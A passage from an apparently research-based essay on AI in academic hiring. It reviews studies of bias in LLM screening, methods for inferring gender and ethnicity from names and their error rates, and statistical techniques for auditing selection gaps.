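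The evidence on Chinese scientists is weaker. In *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, Cook (2026) compared the citations of Chinese and non-Chinese professors in the top 100 US departments of sociology, economics, physics and chemistry. He matched them by gender, rank, decade of PhD, and the prestige of their PhD and current department. Chinese men had more citations than comparable non-Chinese men in every field except chemistry, while Chinese women usually had fewer than comparable non-Chinese women. Cook infers that Chinese men need a stronger record to get the same job and that Chinese women can get it with a weaker one.

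The results could have other explanations. The data cover people who got jobs, not those who applied, and the counts appear to include citations received after hiring. Chinese men might also work in more highly cited subfields. A database that merges several people called Wang Wei would inflate their citations too. However, Cook used career dates and topics to separate people with similar names, and merging wouldn't explain the women's results. In his most striking result, Chinese men in sociology departments ranked below 50th had 9.42 times as many citations as their peers. But the whole sample includes only 53 Chinese sociologists, across both sexes and all levels of prestige, so a few famous people could account for the difference.

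### The case for automation

Given these problems, software could plausibly do better than committees, partly by being more consistent. Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation*, note that readers of letters for medical residencies (specialist training posts for new doctors) agree poorly, largely because they have no common guidelines.

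*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) compared 277 human recruiters in Ecuador with four teams of AI recruiters, each with 277 GPT-4o mini agents. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies by choosing between two similar applicants for each. The researchers scored every human and AI recruiter on how closely their choices followed the AI's typical choice. They had to mix about 89% random choice with 11% ordinary AI behaviour to reproduce the spread of the human recruiters' scores.

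This makes the recruiters look worse than they probably were. Choosing almost at random between two nearly identical applicants is not a mistake. Abril and colleagues point out that the AI's typical choice was a benchmark for machine-like behaviour, not for good or fair hiring. Software that always deducted marks for parental leave, for example, would be consistent but unfair.

Consistency can even make a bias harder to escape. If one committee dislikes Duarte's topic, she can apply elsewhere and hope the next committee doesn't. But if ten universities buy the same software, it may mark her down at all ten for the same reason. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines this risk using real decisions on 1,746 positions at many employers that all used assessments from the same vendor, pymetrics. It gives evidence that such tools can select some groups at much lower rates than others.

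Software may also find candidates whom busy readers miss. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a review of AI in residency programmes, describes a tool that identified 20 overlooked candidates. Another system in the review searched applicants' files for evidence of their values. It seldom reported a value that wasn't there (specificity 0.97), but it missed about a third of those that were (sensitivity 0.64). A committee would therefore risk little by using it to add candidates but could do real harm by using it to reject them.

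The other main argument is transparency. Times Higher Education's *Using AI to assess researchers 'could improve transparency'* (2021) describes a proposal by Rosina Weber of Drexel University and Kedma Duarte of Goiás State University (no relation to the invented candidate). It works roughly like this:

1. The employer supplies CVs that it considers excellent. Weber and her co-author used scientists from a top Brazilian research group.
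2. The software compares them with CVs in Lattes, Brazil's national database of researchers.
3. It works out which attributes, such as publication history or membership of committees, distinguish the excellent group.
4. It uses those attributes to filter candidates, and the employer can see what they are.

Weber argues that employers who choose model CVs are already agreeing to criteria, even if they couldn't state them. The method makes them work out what those criteria are, which is an advantage over a committee whose members each have a private idea of excellence.

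The criteria can still be unfair, and Weber says that the system will reflect its users' biases. Suppose a department supplies the CVs of its ten most admired professors, and nine of them have published every year since their PhD. The software could learn to treat an unbroken publication record as a mark of excellence, and Inês Duarte would lose points for her leave. Once that criterion is written down, someone can object to it and delete it. But the software may also have learned to count papers from the past five years. That criterion looks more reasonable, but it would restore much of the penalty for a candidate whose leave was recent.

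A system trained on past decisions has the same weakness. Amazon's internal hiring tool, which Wilson and colleagues mention, discriminated against women, and the Jobindex software may have inherited its imbalance from earlier recruiters. The Brazilian model that predicted research grants also reproduced the choices of earlier panels. If it had been trained on the Italian competitions of 2008, it could have predicted their results very accurately from how long each candidate had worked at the same university as the committee president.

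Transparency is also harder to achieve with an LLM than with the method Weber described. An LLM can list its criteria and give a reason for each score, but those reasons may not have determined the score. Researchers can still work out which attributes affect the scores. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) borrows a method that economists use to study human recruiters, and varies each attribute of an invented candidate independently of the others. For example, two universities, two publication counts and a career with or without leave make eight possible files, and comparing their scores shows how much each attribute counts.

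I think this is the strongest argument for automation. A university can run those eight files through a model hundreds of times before it hires anyone. It can't ask a committee to review them that many times, and professors who suspected a test might judge more fairly than usual. The advantage exists only if someone runs the test and the university is willing to act on the result.

### Would an academic committee do better with AI?

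Nobody can say with confidence how using AI changes academic committees' judgments. The closest direct comparison is the Jobindex study, which concerns recruiters looking for people to contact, not professors choosing a colleague. It suggests that experienced people can correct some of an AI's bias, whereas the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that people under time pressure mostly repeat it. Search committees have something in common with both groups.

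Whether the software helps probably depends on the committee using it. An accurate, complete record could help a candidate with no friends on an Italian-style committee. But it could make decisions worse in a department whose members already read carefully and apply agreed criteria, because the software would introduce new errors and perhaps make members less inclined to look for them.

A randomised trial registered by Ali et al. (2026) in *AI Integration in Hiring* may provide better evidence on hiring in general. It is designed to test whether AI-assisted screening changes who is selected and how well they perform. A university could run an academic version with a file like Duarte's. Every committee would get the full CV, and some would also get an AI summary. Half the committees in each group would get a database record missing nine works, and the researchers could count how many noticed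 the omission.

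## Measuring group differences when demographic data are missing

To find out whether software treats groups of candidates differently, a university has to know who belongs to which group. Publication databases lack this information because they draw on publications, which give an author's name and employer but not their gender, ethnicity, disability, class background or caring duties. Universities' staff records hold some of these details, but *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* points out that such records are not openly shareable and often have no link to publication data.

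### Why leaving the data out doesn't make a system fair

Software can be biased even if nobody tells it a candidate's gender or race. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés in about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. Nine LLMs then scored how well each candidate fitted the job, and the researchers counted any score at or above a model's median as a pass. For each model, they divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by that of the highest, and did the same for gender. The ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for race and from 0.85 to almost 1 for gender, where 1 would mean equal pass rates.

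These group differences don't prove bias, because the pass rates don't account for qualifications. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which sells a rival product that scored 0.96 for race in the same test. But the study does show that hiding race from a model doesn't guarantee similar results across racial groups.

Sometimes software needs the missing information to interpret the rest of the file, as with Duarte's parental leave. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives a lending example in which a bank that ignores group membership can no longer tell good borrowers from bad ones, so the bank and both groups are worse off.

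### Asking people

Self-report is the best source of demographic data. For disability, class and caring duties it is often the only one, because a name reveals almost nothing about them. But how people describe themselves can change over time and with who is asking. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, cite a finding that 6.1% of the US population changed their answers on race and ethnicity between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. They add that people may answer a mortgage lender differently from an anonymous census. Job applicants might be even warier than mortgage applicants.

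The main weakness of asking researchers for their demographic data is non-response. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) reports a survey emailed to 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, of whom 14% took part. The low response rate mattered less for this study than it would for a university, because the study only needed to compare each person's answers with a computer's guess. Respondents who skipped a question also differed from the rest. The best tool for guessing race was wrong for 14% of respondents overall, but for 51% of the 628 who had not given their gender.

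Non-response can hide a gap completely. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, which shortlists 200 men (20%) and 140 women (14%). It then asks all the applicants for their gender. Men respond at the same rate, 80%, whether or not they were shortlisted, so their shortlisting rate among respondents is still 20%. But 80% of the shortlisted women respond (112 people), compared with only half of the rejected women (430 people). The women's shortlisting rate among respondents is therefore 112 ÷ 542, or 20.7%, and women appear to do slightly better than men.

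Asking all applicants for demographic data when they apply, before they know the result, removes the most obvious cause of this problem. The university can also weight the answers. If half of junior applicants respond and nearly all senior ones do, each junior answer can count about twice as much as a senior one. That corrects for career stage, but not for reasons for not answering that the university has no record of, such as an applicant's fear of discrimination.

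### Guessing gender from a first name

Tools such as genderize.io look up a first name in a large collection of records. If 77% of the people called Leslie in those records are women, the tool estimates a 77% chance that a new Leslie is a woman. Many users then label every Leslie a woman, which mislabels the other 23%.

Lockhart and colleagues compared genderize.io's labels with authors' own descriptions of themselves.

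| Group | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The gender-inference tool was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It was wrong for every non-binary person because it can only classify people as male or female. These figures exclude people it did not classify.

Romanising Chinese names can remove the clue to gender, a problem that more data would not solve. For example, 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one, but both become "Zhang Wei".

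Researchers often exclude people whose names are ambiguous. In their comparison of ChatGPT and REF scores, Kousha and Thelwall used a list of British and American first names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time. They removed any paper whose first author had a name that was not on the list, such as Sam or Pat. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the results describe only authors with clearly gendered names that are familiar in those two countries. This method would probably exclude Zhang Min, the materials scientist, because Min can be a man's or a woman's name.

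*Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that such thresholds disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries and can distort estimates of gender gaps. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022), a study of public transport, rejected a 90% threshold because it would have removed too many women and passengers of colour. Even at a 99% threshold, Lockhart and colleagues still found large differences in accuracy between groups.

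### Guessing ethnicity from a surname and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial breakdown of a surname in the census and adjusts it for where the person lives. People called Lee are 43.8% Asian, 37.3% White, 16.9% Black and 2.0% Hispanic. Suppose one of them lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black, 25% White, 10% Hispanic and 5% Asian. BISG multiplies each surname share by the group's share of the neighbourhood and divides by its share of the country:

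- Black: 16.9 × 60 ÷ 12.4 = 81.8
- Asian: 43.8 × 5 ÷ 5.0 = 43.8
- White: 37.3 × 25 ÷ 66.1 = 14.1
- Hispanic: 2.0 × 10 ÷ 16.5 = 1.2

Rescaled to add up to 100%, these give a 58% chance that this Lee is Black, 31% Asian, 10% White and 1% Hispanic.

Publication databases list an author's employer but not their home address, so researchers who study authors usually have only the name from which to infer race or ethnicity. Kozlowski and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 1.6 million US authors. One approach assigns an author to a group only if at least 90% of people with that surname belong to it. This threshold keeps authors called Washington (91.6% Black) or Rodriguez (94.1% Hispanic) and drops everyone called Lee. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so few Black authors have a surname that meets the threshold. Every version with this threshold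 severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted White ones.

The best tool that Lockhart and colleagues tested was wrong for fewer than 10% of White, Chinese and Korean scholars but for more than half of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars. These error rates are generous to the tool because they count partly correct answers as correct. Tools that guess national origin also vary in accuracy by group. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* reports that NamSor recognised most Polish and Vietnamese names but few Nepalese or Tanzanian ones.

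Methods that infer race from surnames also make errors when women change their surname at marriage. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on records from six US states where voters report their race. It correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who had a partner of another race and shared his surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with such a partner, the method correctly identified 10.9% using their current surnames and 50.6% using their earlier ones.

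### Asking an LLM

LLMs can guess gender and ethnicity without a special list of names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared three LLMs with seven traditional tools. One test used 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose race and gender a research assistant had coded from public profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the assistant's coding of race for 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for a surname tool. The sample deliberately included many difficult names, and weighting it to represent all cited authors made the two about equal (94.3% and 94.6%). Every tool matched the assistant's coding of gender at least 97% of the time.

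Haiku's accuracy depends partly on which names it leaves unlabelled. In a second test, on North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, Haiku labelled only half of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those. It gave no usable answer for 75% of Black voters, 68% of White voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. As a result, it correctly identified only 16.8% of Black voters. In a third test, it gave no gender for 92% of romanised Chinese first names.

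The wording of the request matters a great deal. With one wording, Haiku refused to label 99% of names. Newer models may refuse more or less often, so anyone who uses an LLM to label names should report how many people it left unlabelled in each group and how accurate it was for the rest.

### How errors change the measured gap

In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the true shortlisting rates were 20% and 14%. If a tool labels one in ten men as women and one in ten women as men, and these errors are unrelated to who was shortlisted, the rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 14 = 19.4% for people labelled as men and 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 20 = 14.6% for those labelled as women. The measured gap is therefore 4.8 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 6.

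The same error rate shrinks the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose there are 900 White candidates and 100 Black candidates, again with rates of 20% and 14%. If the tool mislabels one in ten people in each group, it labels 90 Black and 90 White people as Black. Half the "Black" group is then White, and the measured gap falls to 2.9 points.

An evaluator can reverse this arithmetic if the error rates are known and unrelated to the outcome. With equal groups and 10% errors each way, dividing the measured gap of 4.8 points by 0.8 gives the true gap of 6 points. This correction doesn't work when the people the tool mislabels do unusually well or badly. In the table, the true rates and the number of errors stay the same, and only the number of mislabelled people who were shortlisted changes.

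| Shortlisted among 100 men labelled as women | Shortlisted among 100 women labelled as men | Measured rate, men | Measured rate, women | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 19.4% | 14.6% | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 25 | 21.5% | 12.5% | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 5 | 16.5% | 17.5% | −1.0 point |

The last row is extreme, but errors related to the outcome do occur. Lockhart and colleagues warn that a study of bias against East Asian names could not also reliably measure bias against women, because the tool labels nearly half of Chinese women as men. If reviewers gave lower scores to people with Chinese names, many of the women they marked down would be counted as men.

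Guessing people's demographic group from where they live is especially risky, because location is often related to success. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 people. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the rest are in group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points, but a tool that assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would show a gap of 100 points.

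Missing labels can have the same effect. In the North Carolina data, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when calculated from Haiku's labels. Most of the error occurred because Haiku often answered "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the ones it did label were unusually young.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

Kozlowski and colleagues recommend treating each person as a set of probabilities. A shortlisted Lee would count as 0.438 of a shortlisted Asian candidate, 0.373 of a White one, and so on. The estimated shortlisting rate for a group is

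Σ pᵢyᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to the group, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was shortlisted and 0 if not.

This works well for counting people. Pipal and colleagues used one tool's probabilities to estimate the Black share of their voter sample to within 0.3 percentage points. But the method can work badly for comparing groups. Suppose the 2,000 applicants have only two first names, A and B, each shared by 1,000 people. Women make up 80% of those named A and 20% of those named B, and the true shortlisting rates are still 14% for women and 20% for men. Then 15.2% of applicants named A are shortlisted, compared with 18.8% of those named B.

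Labelling everyone by the majority gender for their name gives a gap of 3.6 points. Weighting gives 18.1% for men and 15.9% for women, a gap of 2.2 points. The weighted result is worse because weighting is based on the assumption that men and women with the same name do equally well, which isn't true here.

Chen and colleagues prove that weighting is accurate in large samples if, among people with the same name and location, the outcome is unrelated to group membership. This would be true of software that saw only the name and location, but is much less likely to be true of a committee that reads the whole file and meets the candidates. In the voter data, the true difference between White and Black voters in Democratic registration was 52.9 percentage points. Ordinary labels understated it by 36–65%, and weighting understated it by 58–81%.

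A newer method called BIRDiE estimates people's race and the outcome together. Its main version estimated a gap of 54.1 points, very close to the true gap. But it assumes that, within a racial group and area, the outcome is unrelated to a person's name. Software that marked down distinctively Black names would break that assumption, so BIRDiE could give wrong estimates of the kind of bias a university most wants to find.

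Married surnames break it too. Dasanaike found that women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race differed politically from other women of their own race. As a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. For the simpler weighted estimate, Dasanaike gives the size of the error as

m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ)δ ÷ (m·aₘ + (1 − m)aₒ)

Here m is the share of the group's women who have such a surname. The average probability of belonging to the group is aₘ for those women and aₒ for the group's other women, and δ is the other women's average outcome minus theirs. Suppose 13% of the group's women have such a surname, the tool assigns them a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.7, and 10% of them are shortlisted, compared with 20% of the others. The true shortlisting rate for all the group's women is 18.7%, but the estimate is 19.8%, because the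 method gives very little weight to the women with such surnames, who were shortlisted less often.

### Reporting a range

Each of these methods gives a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check without knowing people's real groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) argue in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that evaluators should report every gap consistent with the data. They consider the case where one dataset has names and outcomes, another has names and groups, and nothing links an individual's group to their outcome. The evaluator calculates the smallest and largest gaps consistent with both datasets.

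The shortlist includes 152 people with the first of the two names and 188 with the second. Since 200 men have the first name and 800 have the second, all 340 shortlisted people could be men. They could also all be women. The table shows how the range of possible gaps narrows as names become more informative. The true gap is 6 points in every case.

| Share of people whose gender matches their name's majority | Possible gap |
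|---|---|
| 80% | −34 to 34 points |
| 97% | −0.4 to 11.6 points |
| 99% | 3.9 to 7.9 points |

In the first row, the university learns nothing useful about the gap from names. In the last row, it can be sure that men did better, before allowing for chance. Bounds therefore work well for gender when applicants have familiar, clearly gendered names, but they will often be too wide for race. Extra assumptions can narrow them. For example, the university might assume that men and women with the same name never differ by more than ten points, but it would have to defend that choice.

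Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a university measures a 4.8-point gender gap in shortlisting rates and knows that its tool mislabels 10% of each gender. For the true gap to be zero, the mislabelled women's rate would have to be 24 points higher than the mislabelled men's. If that seems implausible, the university can be fairly confident that a gap exists.

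Repeating the analysis with different settings can show how much the estimates depend on those settings. Pipal and colleagues ran BIRDiE with three ways of handling geography. With the least informative probabilities, the three estimates differed by up to 14.9 points, and the least accurate was off by 12.0. With the most informative, they differed by 4.3 points, and the least accurate was off by 2.3. A wide spread is a warning that the estimates may be wrong, but a narrow one doesn't prove that they are right, because they could all share the same error.

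### Whether to guess at all

Lockhart and colleagues object that assigning people a gender denies them a say in their own identity. Some people publish under initials or choose an androgynous name to avoid being assigned one. Misgendering can cause real harm, particularly to transgender people, and tools with two categories reinforce the idea that no others exist. Lockhart and colleagues point out that researchers are generally content not to guess people's sexuality, disability or class from their names, however useful the information might be. They think it is sometimes right not to use the technology.

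Another objection, made in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), is that nobody can know a tool's error rate in a new setting without asking people there how they identify. A university that has asked everyone doesn't need the tool, but one that has asked only a sample can at least use the answers to measure the tool's errors.

The usual argument for collecting or inferring demographic data is that people can't correct a disparity they can't see. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites Scottish health records in which poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* accepts that asking people their gender is more accurate and more ethical than inferring it, but says that asking isn't feasible for large studies of old publications and that automated methods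 are therefore unavoidable.

That reply is convincing for a study of millions of authors, some of whom have died, but much weaker for a university, which is already in contact with every applicant and can ask them. Guessing is also easier to defend when it produces only group totals. Kozlowski and colleagues say that inferred race should never be treated as a fact about an individual, so a guess should not appear in a candidate's file.

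Names are the right measure when the question is how evaluators react to them. If a non-binary scholar is called Sarah, a committee or an LLM will probably treat the scholar as a woman. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based methods for studying how people are perceived, provided that nobody confuses this with how they identify.

### Keeping the answers away from the committee

Applicants may be more willing to answer demographic questions if they trust that the people judging them will never see their answers. US lenders already do something similar for some loans. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may ask applicants about their background if answering is voluntary, does not affect the decision and serves only to check compliance. Anzenberg and colleagues likewise used candidates' reported race and gender only to evaluate the models.

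Where the law allows a university to collect this information, it could separate the data as follows:

1. Each applicant gets a random code and fills in the demographic form separately from the application.
2. An equality office stores the codes with the answers. It has no access to scores or decisions.
3. The department stores the same codes with the scores and decisions. It has no access to the answers.
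4. An analyst outside both offices matches the codes, calculates the rates for each group and reports only those rates.

The analyst could work for a trusted third party, an outside organisation that does this for several universities. A head of department would find it harder to pressure an outsider, and a software vendor could learn how its product performed without receiving personal details. The main vulnerability is the person who can match the codes, so that person needs strict limits on what they keep and for how long.

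Results for small groups can still identify individuals. If a department interviews six candidates and the report shows that the only disabled one was rejected, everyone on the committee will know who that was. Lockhart and colleagues left out any group with fewer than ten people, partly to protect their respondents. A single lectureship will rarely attract ten applicants from every group, so the university would have to combine data from several years or departments. A third party could combine data from several universities, which might be the only way to measure gaps for small groups such as disabled candidates in one field.

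## Testing a system for bias

Demographic data let a university compare how groups fare in its real hiring searches. Some of the most useful tests don't need such data, because the evaluator writes the test files and chooses the names on them.

### Changing one feature of a file

A counterfactual audit changes one feature of a file, such as the name, and compares the system's outputs. The method began with matched résumés sent to real employers (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, 2026). Software is easier to test than employers because, if a model keeps no memory between requests, processing one version of a file can't affect its output for the next.

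An evaluator might submit Inês Duarte's file unchanged, then as João Duarte's, then with a better-known university, then without the parental leave. When changing the name, the evaluator has to replace it everywhere, including in the publication list and the letters. Howell and colleagues found that real paper titles can also reveal the author, so altered titles are safer.

The evaluator should compare two named versions, not a named version with an anonymous one. When Howell and colleagues added an author's name to an anonymous paper, the reviewer's rejection rate fell by 1.7 percentage points on average, more than three times the effect of the university's prestige. An evaluator who compared a version naming João Duarte only with an anonymous one would attribute to his gender an effect that any name might have had.

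Changes in author position need more care, because some of them should affect the output. Suppose the evaluator moves Rosa Zamora from last author to the middle of the author list on all ten papers. In neuroscience the summary should change, but if she were an economist whose co-authors always used alphabetical order, it shouldn't. Before running the test, the evaluator therefore has to write down whether the summary should change. Howell and colleagues presented every paper as the work of one author and left author position to future research.

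A counterfactual audit can't find Duarte's nine missing works, because they are missing from every version. It measures how much the output depends on a feature, but not whether any output is right. A name can suggest nationality, social class or age as well as gender, so using many names is safer than using one pair.

### Running the same file again

An evaluator also needs to know how much the output varies when the file stays the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* with 572 CVs for 11 jobs. They ran each unchanged CV seven times through four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In an average run, 29.6% of the CVs in Luna's usual top five fell out of the top five, compared with 18.3% for Sol.

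They then added one line to each CV giving a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Depending on the line, this removed between 24.5% and 50.0% of Luna's top five and between 3.7% and 14.8% of Sol's. An auditor who ran each version once could easily report that a woman's name had removed a third of the shortlist, even though rerunning the original CVs would have removed a similar share.

A system can be consistent and still judge CVs poorly. Laya, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, gave identical results every time. But adding any line, even "Gender: Male", removed 12–24% of its top five, and the model was only slightly better than guessing when separating suitable CVs from unsuitable ones.

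Neither GPT-6 model showed a statistically significant average effect of gender, ethnicity or origin. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because noise can hide a small bias. If a score varies between runs with standard deviation s, and the evaluator compares two versions of n files with k runs of each, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

s × √(2 ÷ nk)

Luna's scores had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points out of 100. With 40 files and one run of each version, the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way. With ten runs of each version, it falls to about 0.6. These margins assume the change has the same effect on every file, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider.

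Testing many groups and fields raises the risk of false alarms. Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests within separate fields. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive among 65 independent tests is about 96%, so they used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. In another set of comparisons, Black authors at prestigious universities seemed to face more rejections (p = 0.027), but after correction the p-value was 0.914.

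### The June 2026 audit of résumé screening

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit, covering 14 models and entry-level jobs at big US companies. They built pairs of candidates who had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. In the role of a hiring manager, each model output only "yes" or "no" on whether to give the candidate a phone interview. Each model assessed four pairs for each of 6,006 job adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total. Another 48,048 pairs compared men with women, using 13 of the models.

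Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said yes to only the White candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could easily be chance. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186

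and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs that share an advert aren't independent, so Gao and colleagues also repeated the analysis with whole adverts as the unit, which didn't change the conclusions.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
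|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 for women | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not significant | 0.68 for women | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women | 2.3% |

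GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured White candidates or men. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names and ten of 12 favoured women, although two of the nine results for Black names are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their comparison includes only one older model.

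The last column may matter more to an individual applicant. GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap on either measure, yet its answers for the two names differed in 7.4% of pairs. GPT-OSS-120B advanced only about 13% of candidates, and in roughly 45% of the cases where it advanced a candidate, it rejected the same candidate under the other name. Gao and colleagues relied on a setting meant to make answers repeatable, instead of running the files again, so nobody can tell how many of these differences the names caused.

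### How the task changes the result

A model's bias can change direction from one task to another. In the résumé audit, GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.85 points and Black candidates by 0.61. When Howell and colleagues told it to act as an editor and score research papers, it scored papers by women and by Black authors about 0.2% lower. These effects are all small, but the reversal means that a vendor's clean audit of résumé screening is little evidence about a system that scores papers.

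The choice of question can reverse the result. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, about 120 résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But most recommended paying women slightly less. An audit of hiring recommendations alone would have missed the bias against women in pay.

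Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman with different documents, then swapped the genders and asked again. For desirable outcomes such as a promotion or a university place, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender field but leaving the names lowered this to 54.1%. For undesirable outcomes such as redundancy, the choices were almost even. Ethnicity made little difference.

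Most of the models also tended to choose whichever candidate came first, so an evaluator should present every pair in both orders. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favored women when comparing two résumés but came closer to parity when rating each one alone. A university should therefore test a system in the format it plans to use.

The job advert is part of that format. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six models with different adverts. Recommendations for women were weaker when the advert used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but the job titles also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole effect. In the test for racial bias, the job titles stayed the same, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effects may be smaller in practice,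 because the models were tiny by current standards and the files stated each candidate's gender or race outright. Still, testing with the department's real advert takes no extra effort.

### Checking summaries

A summary doesn't come with a number to compare, so an evaluator has to choose something to measure. The simplest measure is the share of claims that the researcher's file doesn't support. The evaluator splits each summary into separate claims and marks each one as supported by the file, contradicted by it or absent from it. Software can do most of this if a person checks a sample.

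Testing for omissions requires someone who knows the field to list, before reading any summaries, perhaps ten facts from each file that a committee would need. For Zamora, one would be that she is last author on all her papers. The evaluator then counts how many of the listed facts appear in each summary.

Suppose a model summarises 40 files, each under a man's name and a woman's name. In 30 of the men's summaries and 20 of the women's, it mentions that the candidate leads a group. In 12 pairs the fact appears only under the man's name, and in two pairs only under the woman's. An exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.013. But if the evaluator tested ten facts this way, a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005, so this result would be only suggestive. The evaluator would do better to choose one main measure beforehand, such as the total number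 of omitted facts.

Assessing tone requires human raters who don't know whose file they are reading. The evaluator removes names and pronouns from the summaries, shuffles them and asks two people to rate how strong each candidate sounds. If the raters often disagree about the same summary, a small difference between groups is weak evidence of bias.

Nghiem and colleagues found that averages can hide large changes in a few applications. An evaluator should therefore also read the pairs with the largest differences and compare them with repeat runs of the same file.

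Nghiem and colleagues also suggest running each real file twice under its own name and having a person review any file whose result changes. In their data, this would have caught most of the name-sensitive applications without anyone knowing an applicant's group. It wouldn't catch a consistent bias, such as a model calling every woman a "collaborator" and every man a "leader".

### Comparing selection rates

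Outcome tests use real applicants instead of invented ones. The best known is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the system is. In the résumé audit, Claude 3 Haiku approved about 25% of candidates, so its 5.8-point gender gap means it approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The resulting ratio of 0.79 fails. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91%, so its race gap gives a ratio of 0.98, which passes even though it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones. When a system rejects few people, an evaluator should compare rejection rates too.

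Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US federal employment regulator is close to rescinding the guidelines behind the rule. The calculation doesn't depend on them because, as the National Law Review points out, adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues showed how much the result depends on what the evaluator groups together. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and every other racial group also passed.

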